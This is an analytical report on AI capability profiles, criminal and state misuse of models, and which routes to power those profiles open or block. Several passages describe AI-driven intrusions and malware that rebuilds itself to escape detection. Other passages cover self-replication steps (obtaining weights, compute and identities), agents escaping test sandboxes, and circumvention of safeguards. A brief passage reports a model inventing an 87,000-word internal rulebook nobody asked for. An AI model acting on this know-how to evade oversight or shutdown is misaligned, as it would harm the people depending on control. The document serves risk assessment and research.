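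A later analysis by Anthropic staff supports Wilkes's view. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that the group used 30 distinct techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts it rated as medium risk. The group stood out because its software let Claude link those techniques with little human help.

### Remote jobs and ransomware for sale

North Korean operators used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. About 61% of their use was for building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% for other programming and scripts, 10% for interview preparation and 3% for server software. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the activity was consistent with people already in a job.

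Anthropic concluded that these operators could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. That may be too strong, since competent programmers also ask basic questions. But if it is roughly right, AI helped the operators far more than it helped the novices in the laboratory trial, probably because remote programming happens almost entirely through code and text, so the model can do most of the work itself.

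According to the FBI, such schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But they existed before AI, and nobody has measured how much AI added. They also still needed people. OpenAI's June report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes similar operators who automated CV writing but recruited people in the United States to receive company laptops. OpenAI could not tell how often the scheme succeeded.

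Another user, based in the UK, sold ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this seller, too, could not have built the product without Claude. It does not report how many packages the seller sold.

### Romance and investment scams

Scammers mostly used models to translate and write messages. OpenAI's October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One network invited people to an investment chat group in which the "expert" and the other investors were all fictitious. The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese all at once. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for ordinary office work, such as schedules and dormitory assignments.

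A Telegram bot for romance scammers had more than 10,000 monthly users. It advertised Claude as its model for emotionally intelligent replies. The number of victims is unknown.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives a rare estimate of how many people an AI-assisted scam defrauded. A network in Cambodia ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff, helped by ChatGPT, later pressed the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Messages that the scammers pasted into ChatGPT implied an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify.

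The same skills also help potential victims. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. AI may still have caused more losses than it prevented, because one successful scam can cost a victim thousands of dollars, while many people who checked a message might never have paid.

### Influence operations with few readers

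Influence operations used models to write posts and comments for fake accounts. OpenAI rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, the lowest impact, to 6. The table gives results for four operations from its two 2025 reports:

| Operation and likely origin | Measured response | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, Iran | 150 to 350 views for a typical post, with no likes or shares | 1 |
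| High Five, a marketing company in the Philippines | Thousands of comments, most with no likes or replies and none with more than nine | 2 |
| Stop News, Russia | An average of 105 likes per TikTok video and 5,100 views per YouTube video | 2 |
| Sneer Review, China | About 10,000 views for a typical post by its main account, and 25,000 likes for two TikTok videos | Low 3 at most |

Even the best of these results may be inflated. Sneer Review generated 220 comments for one TikTok video that displayed only 199, so it probably wrote most of the visible comments itself. Views and likes also don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

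Unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, these influence operations first had to attract an audience. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity probably mattered more than the text. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found no breakthrough for influence operations in 2025.

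Large operations still needed many people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports implied that these involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

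### Malware that calls a model while running

Most malware contains all its instructions when it reaches a victim's computer. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware that queried a language model for new instructions while it ran. The group had seen two of four such programs in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

The first one it saw in live use was PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine. The malware requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open Chinese model, for gathering documents and information about the infected computer. A programmer could have written these simple commands into the malware in advance, so the model added little new ability.

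PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental programs, was meant to evade antivirus software by having Gemini regularly rewrite its code. Google found parts of it unfinished and judged it unable to break into a network. Programs that rely on a company's model are also vulnerable because the company can cut off access, as Google did here.

### What was rare or absent in 2025

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages describe that sample and not all attackers.

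About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Most attackers therefore used AI to prepare and did the adaptive work inside a victim's network without it.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of their study to 56% in the next six. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score measures how concerning an account's use of AI was, not whether its attacks worked.

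New methods of attack were rare too. In October 2025 OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the gains of late 2025 as productivity gains. These reports are compatible with Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, since attackers who need fewer skilled people can do much more with familiar techniques.

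No model started a campaign on its own in any of these cases. People decided to commit the crime or gather the intelligence, and they supplied the accounts, servers and payment channels.

### Larger attacks in 2026

By September 2026, every kind of attacker Anthropic had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the approach of the 2025 espionage campaign. CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's findings as showing that state-sponsored hackers no longer had a skill advantage over lone criminals. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards.

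One case was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The group stole designs and software for military drones, as well as more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in a related theft, which affected more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

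These cases are much stronger evidence of harm than the "handful" of intrusions in 2025. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and people still set the targets and reviewed what to take. One of the criminals also carelessly exposed parts of their own infrastructure.

In the largest theft of 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that an employee downloaded a tampered tool in June, and that an engineer downloaded malicious code in September after an interview for a fake job. On October 20, the attackers used a compromised computer and an AI tool to take control of two developers' systems. Nine days later, they moved cryptocurrency out of five of Binance's wallets in four minutes.

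The AI tool used in the $6 billion theft was Binance's own, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). None of the steps Binance described required the attackers to have a model of their own, so the theft is weak evidence that AI made them more skilled, and better evidence that a company's internal AI tools can help an intruder who gains control of them. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

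### The skills behind each use

The table lists the main uses seen in 2025. "Persona" means keeping up a fictitious character, such as a job applicant or a romantic partner.

| Use | Skills it drew on | What people supplied | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Code, knowledge, language, speed | Standing instructions and a cover story | One person reached at least 17 organisations in about a month; payments unknown |
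| Espionage | Code, knowledge, speed | Targets, standard tools and approval of the main steps | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets, with few hours of human work |
| Remote-worker fraud | Code, language, persona | False identities and people to receive laptops | Salaries from technology companies; AI's contribution unmeasured |
| Selling ransomware | Code, knowledge | Marketing and a sales site | Products priced at $400 to $1,200; sales unknown |
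| Romance and investment scams | Language, persona, speed | Advertisements, accounts, staff and payment channels | Fluent messages in many languages; probably hundreds of victims a month for one network |
| Influence operations | Language, persona, speed | Fake accounts and political themes | Thousands of cheap posts and comments, usually with few readers |
| Malware that calls a model | Code | The malware, a way to deliver it and access to a model | Commands written on demand, with little new ability so far |

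## What the strong and weak cases have in common

In 2025, criminals and spies mostly used AI for code, knowledge, language and speed, the same skills where models were strongest relative to people. The table lists the nine skills from the earlier cases.

| Skill | Late 2025 | Compared with | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Ahead of the students, behind one AtCoder finalist | ICPC university teams; AtCoder finalists | Ahead of every AtCoder finalist |
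| Expert knowledge | Ahead: 93% to 70% on GPQA Diamond | Specialists with PhD-level training | Ahead, with top scores near 96% |
| Persuasion by text | Ahead by 4.6 points | Elite debaters | Ahead in tests up to May; speech untested |
| Speed of office work | 90 times faster before review, 1.4 times after it | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Faster and cheaper to run, but people still have to check the work |
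| Long software tasks | Even odds on tasks of about 5 hours | Professionals new to the project | Even odds at about 16 hours by May, the limit of the test |
| Memory between sessions | Far behind: 0 points out of 10 | Well-educated adults | Still dependent on notes and other outside help |
| Using a computer's screen | Slightly behind: 66% to 72% | Students new to the programs | Ahead on two-minute tasks; about 42% of much longer ones completed |
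| Visual puzzles and space | Behind: 54% to 66% on ARC-AGI-2, 13% to 89% on clocks | Ordinary adults | Ahead on ARC-AGI-2, behind on spatial puzzles (74% to 94%) |
| Robot manipulation | Far behind | Most adults, by estimate | At most 13% success in any category of unpractised tasks |

The baselines differ, and none of the common explanations for the pattern fits every row.

### Automatic checking

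Automatic checks let developers train a model on a huge number of attempts. Programming contests fit this explanation best. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that nearly all benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than the real work they represent.

Persuasion doesn't fit this pattern, because a political argument has no correct answer to check against. Developers can train a second model to predict which replies will change people's minds, but commercial models were already persuasive without that step. They had learned partly from the choices of human workers who, as Mitchell describes, pick the best of several responses. Such preferences can guide training even when there is no correct answer.

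Computer use also fits the pattern poorly. Models were weak at it in early 2025, even though a program could check whether an agent had edited a spreadsheet correctly. Practice took a lot of time and computing, since each attempt needed a simulated computer and could last 40 minutes. Once developers worked on the problem, models passed the human baseline within about a year. Automatic checking may therefore be a better predictor of how fast a gap can close than of how large it is at the start.

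Companies also choose which gaps to work on. Ethan Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that they concentrate on whatever is holding their products back, as they did with mathematics. A skill that has looked out of reach for years can then improve suddenly.

### Plentiful text and scarce records

Developers had vast amounts of text and code to train on, but few recordings of physical work. Robots fit this explanation well.

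*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) extends the argument to thinking. People publish finished programs and essays but seldom record how they noticed that a plan was failing. Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web app with three chess positions, each allowing checkmate in one move. None could do it reliably in ten attempts. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often set up illegal positions. In separate sessions, Claude Code had a chess library that could have detected the mistake, but kept repeating the failed approach even after feedback.

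A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the models' poor memory between sessions, because their weights stop changing before release and more text would not help. It only partly explains their trouble reading clocks. Photographs of clocks are common, but too many show 10:10, and the variety of training examples matters as well as their number.

### A model that can't finish an almost solved puzzle

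*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions written by a conventional algorithm. Each solution was a line of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop at the end. The model learned to predict the next symbol.

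It then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on all but two of those it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

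Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none that close. The training data contained a million final moves, but each came after a long series of other moves. Bhatia notes that this is the reverse of how people fail, since a person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones.

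Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this model, but its developer would first have to know they were missing. Frontier models are only loosely comparable, because they learn from far more varied material and can write a program to solve the puzzle. Without tools, though, they could also fail at sliding tiles. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a smaller version with eight tiles. In one test, separate software supplied only the valid moves, and none of the models solved any puzzles. The models still had to plan and keep track of the board, so the cause may be different from the gap in Bhatia's training data.

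### Short tasks and a common scale

Short tests can hide weak memory and judgement. This fits the results for computer use in 2026, when agents that beat people on two-minute tasks often forgot constraints or missed new messages during longer ones.

But some of the worst failures of 2025 were on very short tasks. One was reading a clock, which takes a person seconds. Epoch AI noted that the best systems of the time scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks. It also gave an opposite example, in which models quickly found information in texts that would take most people days to read.

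In 2025, METR compared several skills on one scale, the 50% time horizon, using nine existing benchmarks and estimates of how long their tasks take people. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as in its own software tests, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

Time horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to more than 200, while those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is 1 to 2.5 minutes. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at the four-month doubling time METR reported for software.

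Inaccurate clicks explain only part of this gap. Horizons were also short on WebArena, a benchmark that gives agents the underlying text of a web page instead of a picture.

The figures are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, the human times came from one METR researcher's attempts at 28 questions. The scale also fails where longer material isn't much harder. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. Even so, ordinary measurement error can't easily explain a fortyfold gap, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

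### What evolution made easy

People find seeing and grasping easy because evolution refined these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. Algebra is only a few thousand years old, and most people find it hard. Machines did not evolve to see and grasp, so these skills may be harder for them than algebra. The difficulty of robot manipulation fits this explanation.

Language and face recognition don't fit the evolutionary explanation. Evolution prepared people for both, but a classification that Mineault and colleagues use puts them among AI's strongest abilities. Reading clocks is the opposite kind of exception, since children have to learn it and models still did badly. The evolutionary explanation accounts better for people's surprise at a model's failures than for the failures themselves.

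Models' weakness at controlling robots could be due to scarce recordings, expensive practice or people's evolutionary head start, so it doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Language, persuasion and computer use are more informative. Models were good at language despite people's evolutionary advantage, and at persuasion despite the lack of correct answers. In both cases, developers had plenty of text and could collect human feedback. Computer use improved quickly once developers invested in practice. These cases suggest that varied training material and affordable feedback matter most. The main exception is memory between sessions, which is limited by how developers build and deploy the models.

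### Whether profiles are getting smoother

By late 2026, some of the largest gaps had closed, but researchers disagreed about what this meant. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgement, and no longer simple errors or invented facts.

Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was an accurate but joyless 15-week website, and its next was a childish game with bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without accounting for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, a difference in taste or the instructions.

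In another test, Mollick told Fable to stop building new 3D worlds and polish the ones it had. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the tests, Fable set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

These are one expert's impressions, and Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Excluding robots alone makes a capability profile look much more even. Models also kept failing at simple tasks in 2026. John August (2026), a screenwriter, found in July that leading models were terrible at jigsaw puzzles, and they still failed many other spatial puzzles in November.

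Mitchell argues that the deeper cause of the failures is that models lack a humanlike understanding, because they learn mainly from language while people learn by acting in the world and caring about the results. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that adding irrelevant details to math problems made every model they tested much less accurate. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190.

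Mineault and colleagues think models also lack abilities such as monitoring their own work and changing a failing strategy. They propose training models on records of eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity. But ARC-AGI-2 is a problem for the view that models need a body or such data. Of the 37 benchmarks in three companies' launch reports, it is one of only two that clearly test the abilities Mineault and colleagues consider neglected, and models nearly solved it within 18 months. This supports their claim that abilities improve once developers measure them, but it also suggests that ordinary training may be enough to improve them.

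Their evidence from METR's time horizons is harder to dismiss. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that leading models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The length they complete 80% of the time remained about a fifth of that. Models came to handle much longer tasks, but their success rate still fell just as steeply with task length.

Mineault and colleagues put the ratio for people at 4%, and take the difference as a sign that people are better at recovering from errors. That comparison is weak. They use a human 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, so a ratio of 4% implies that people fail one in five tasks lasting less than four minutes. METR attributes many of the failed human attempts to a lack of relevant expertise or effort, so they are little evidence of how well people correct their mistakes.

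In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compared six Google and OpenAI systems on more than 19,000 test questions. They used language models to rate how much each question required of eight abilities, then estimated each system's abilities from which questions it got right. The systems had similar strengths and weaknesses even when their overall levels differed. They were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and reasoning about objects.

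The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also less weak at planning than the others. It scored 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best, on a scale where one point equals one level of difficulty. Its reasoning about objects was still poor. The results conflict with Mineault and colleagues' view that models lack social reasoning, although models may pass written social tests by recognising familiar patterns.

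The similar shapes are weaker evidence of jaggedness than they appear. The tests were mostly text, several of the systems were small, and Prunty and colleagues profiled no people. The same difficulty level may also be harder to reach in reasoning about objects than in factual memory. If so, every system would have a dip in reasoning about objects, and people might too.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure unevenness. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above people in one skill and 1 below in another, and later versions move to 6 above and 1 above. The jaggedness index rises from 1.5 to 2.5. But if the skill scores are clipped at 3, the index falls to 1.0. A test with a maximum score has the same effect, because once a model reaches the maximum, further gains in that skill don't change its score.

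Skills also improve at different rates. In METR's comparison, the horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every three months, which is about 16-fold growth a year. METR measured Tesla's self-driving software by the distance between human interventions, and that horizon grew only about 1.5-fold a year. If those rates continued, both skills would improve, but the gap between them would widen.

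In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes the writer Tomas Pueyo's argument that this unevenness may not matter, because a model can still overtake people at everything if its weakest skills keep improving. Mollick replied that some weaknesses, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be much harder to fix than researchers expect.

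## Which routes to power the profile opened or blocked

A model's weakness in a skill blocks a route to power only if the route depends on that skill and nobody else can supply it. Even then, the model or its user may succeed by trying often enough, if failures don't set them back much.

### One weak step among five

Suppose an operation has five steps, and all of them have to succeed. A model succeeds 95% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the whole operation succeeds about one time in six:

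0.95⁴ × 0.20 ≈ 16%

Suppose a plan has five independent steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on each of four steps but only 20% of the time on the fifth. It would complete the plan about 16% of the time. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise this only to 20%, while handing the weak step to a person who succeeds 90% of the time would raise it to about 73%. A model that usually fails alone can therefore be very useful to someone who has the one skill it lacks.

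Repeated attempts can also get past the weak step. If 20 attempts are independent and failure carries no penalty, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.163)²⁰ ≈ 97%

But if the first failure exposes the operation and ends it, the chance stays at 16%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation, someone who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability:

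p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

In this example, that is 66% if one failure in ten ends the operation and 28% if half of them do.

Attempts on the same target are often not independent, because a model that fails a task tends to fail it every time. If the weak step always fails on four targets out of five, retrying won't help with those four, but an attacker who tries 20 different targets still has a 97% chance of at least one success. A model's weak skills therefore protect a particular bank much better than they protect banks in general.

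### The seven routes in 2025

The table applies this reasoning to each route. "With people" means that people set the goal and did the steps the model could not.

| Route | Strength that helped | Main weakness in 2025 | With people | Model alone | Weakness eased by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Code, knowledge, speed | Long attacks, invented findings | Open | Mostly blocked | Largely |
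| Persuasion | Many relevant facts at once | Finding and keeping an audience | Partly open | Mostly blocked | Little sign of it |
| Weapons and technology | Expert knowledge | Laboratory work, finished designs | Partly open to specialists | Blocked | Partly, for design |
| Earning money | Cheap, fast code and office work | Reliability, need for checking | Open | Mostly blocked | Partly |
| AI research | Code, running experiments | Judgement about what to try | Open | Blocked | Partly |
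| Physical force | Knowledge of machines | Controlling robots | Mostly blocked | Blocked | Little |
| Strategy | Knowledge, short-term planning | Memory, judgement | Partly open | Blocked | Partly |

These verdicts are judgements, and they are least certain for strategy, which nobody has tested as a whole.

### Hacking and persuasion

A model that often failed could still be useful to attackers in 2025, because they could pick the easiest of many targets and see at once whether a stolen password worked. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the best models completed half of the tasks meant for an apprentice, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025 one model became the first to complete any tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

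Complete attacks were much harder. The institute built a practice network with nine hidden pieces of text, each of which takes a series of actions to reach. It published results for the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest but seldom the other two, even when they attempted each separately. xAI (2025) reported that outside testers rated its Grok 4 below a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

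Better scaffolds made repeated attempts cheaper. The institute's best one reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised scaffold needed, so the same budget would cover more than seven times as many attempts. By 2026 agents did nearly all the work in some thefts, although people still chose the victims.

For persuasion, the weak step was instead reaching an audience repeatedly. Models could out-argue experts, but influence operations seldom found readers, and the effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months. A campaign with an existing audience or a company with a popular chatbot can supply this step. The UK AI Security Institute found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, so many people already return to a chatbot by choice. A model acting alone has no such audience unless its developer or an operator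 provides one.

### Weapons and physical force

A person can make up for a model's weakness at a step only if they have the skill themselves. xAI considered expert-level biology the most worrying ability of Grok 4, which scored well above human experts. But in the randomised laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. Specialists already have the practical skills and could use a model to save time on design. The UK AI Security Institute thinks AI help might cut the time needed to design a ring of DNA from weeks to days, although models in 2025 could not finish the design on their own.

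Repeated attempts also cost more in a laboratory than on a computer, since each takes materials and days or weeks of work.

Safeguards added another step for anyone who wanted a model's help with a weapon. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer forbidden biology questions, and more than seven hours to do the same with a system released six months later. Open models are much harder to protect, because users can easily remove the training that makes them refuse. The institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models, so safeguards delay access to a skill more than they prevent it.

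For other technologies, the main uncertainty is how much thinking alone can achieve. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, imagines an AI that automates all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and asks how many years' worth of progress those fields would then make in a single year. She thinks many people who expect such an AI soon but worry little about it assume the physical world will still change slowly.

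Physical force was the most blocked route. Robots failed at most unfamiliar tasks, and a failed attempt could break the robot. People can do the physical work themselves, but then the model contributes only advice. Robot control had improved little by late 2026. In a November debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

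### Earning money and strategy

The companies that owned the models earned far more from them than criminals are known to have earned. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. Todd points out that revenue also pays for computing power, so this route to power directly supports AI research.

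Buyers paid despite the models' unreliability because employees could check the work. A model acting alone would have had to find customers, satisfy them without that check, and receive the money. Banks ask for proof of identity, which a model does not have. But people can choose to give models access, and the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that they were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets.

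Strategy depends on memory over months and judgement about unclear situations, the models' weakest skills in 2025. In the known crimes, people set the long-term goal and the model made tactical decisions in pursuit of it. Repeated attempts help less with strategy than on any other route, because opponents react. A company that can test 10,000 programs in private still can't make 20 independent attempts to take over the same rival. Better notes and longer context windows eased the memory problem in 2026. Judgement improved less clearly, according to the research tests by Kinniment and colleagues.

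### Could a model copy itself?

A model that could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute tests the skills this would take with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks. The institute's published trend covers 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

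The tasks fall into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access. In one task, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy time on a cloud provider's computers. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and did worse at installing a copy and keeping it running.

The institute tested simplified versions of these skills separately. A real attempt would require all of them in sequence, without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete them all about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and weaker performance on the later stages would lower that figure. Detection would make it hard to try again. But a model whose weights are already public would not have to steal them, and a human accomplice could supply an identity and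 a bank account.

The tests measure ability, not inclination, and the institute had no evidence in 2025 that models tried to copy themselves without instructions. However, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents in 2026 in which agents got out of restricted test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites.

### Why AI research could change the other verdicts

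Better AI research could reduce every weakness in the table. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system with one "superpower" could use it to acquire the others. A system that excels at improving AI could keep raising its intelligence until it also excelled at hacking, persuasion and the other skills. A system that excels at strategy could acquire them indirectly, by arranging for people to improve it.

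The argument assumes an ability far beyond that of people, which no model had in 2025. It also assumes that progress in one skill carries over to the rest. An automated researcher might find ways for robots to learn from fewer demonstrations, but someone would still have to build the robots and test them in real time.

A weaker version of the argument does not assume that the model has a superpower. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that writing and running code is a major bottleneck in AI research. A model that is good at programming could therefore speed up that research even if it produces few good ideas, because people can supply them. It could also schedule experiments and improve the software that runs them, so that the same chips can run more experiments.

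How much this helps depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming takes 60% of a project's time and a model makes it ten times faster, the project finishes about 2.2 times as fast. Even faster programming could not raise that above 2.5 times, because the rest of the work would still take people as long as before.

Failures also do unusually little damage in this field, because a company can run experiments privately, score many of them automatically, and discard the bad ones without alerting anyone.

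### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

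METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considers figures from about 1.3 to 3 plausible. The main public measurement is an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
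| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The main estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

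An increase in speed does not show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important evidence for its conclusions. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis too.

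The redactions weaken the report as public evidence, but they don't show that the hidden evidence was poor. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In August the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and described more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic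 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

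### How much faster researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to more than double their pace for the total to double. Let c be the share of the original progress that came from computing power. The methods then have to improve faster by this factor:

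(2 − c) / (1 − c)

The factor is 2.5 if computing power accounted for a third of the original progress, and 3 if it accounted for half. Cotra estimates 2 to 3, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so doubling the pace takes 4 times as much work and tripling it takes 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to be about 10 times as productive.

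Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which seems to fit but is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR's research has also shown that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. The researchers need a smaller gain if experiments and labour substitute for each other more easily than in Cotra's simple model.

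### Why Google reported no speed-up

A month before METR published its assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

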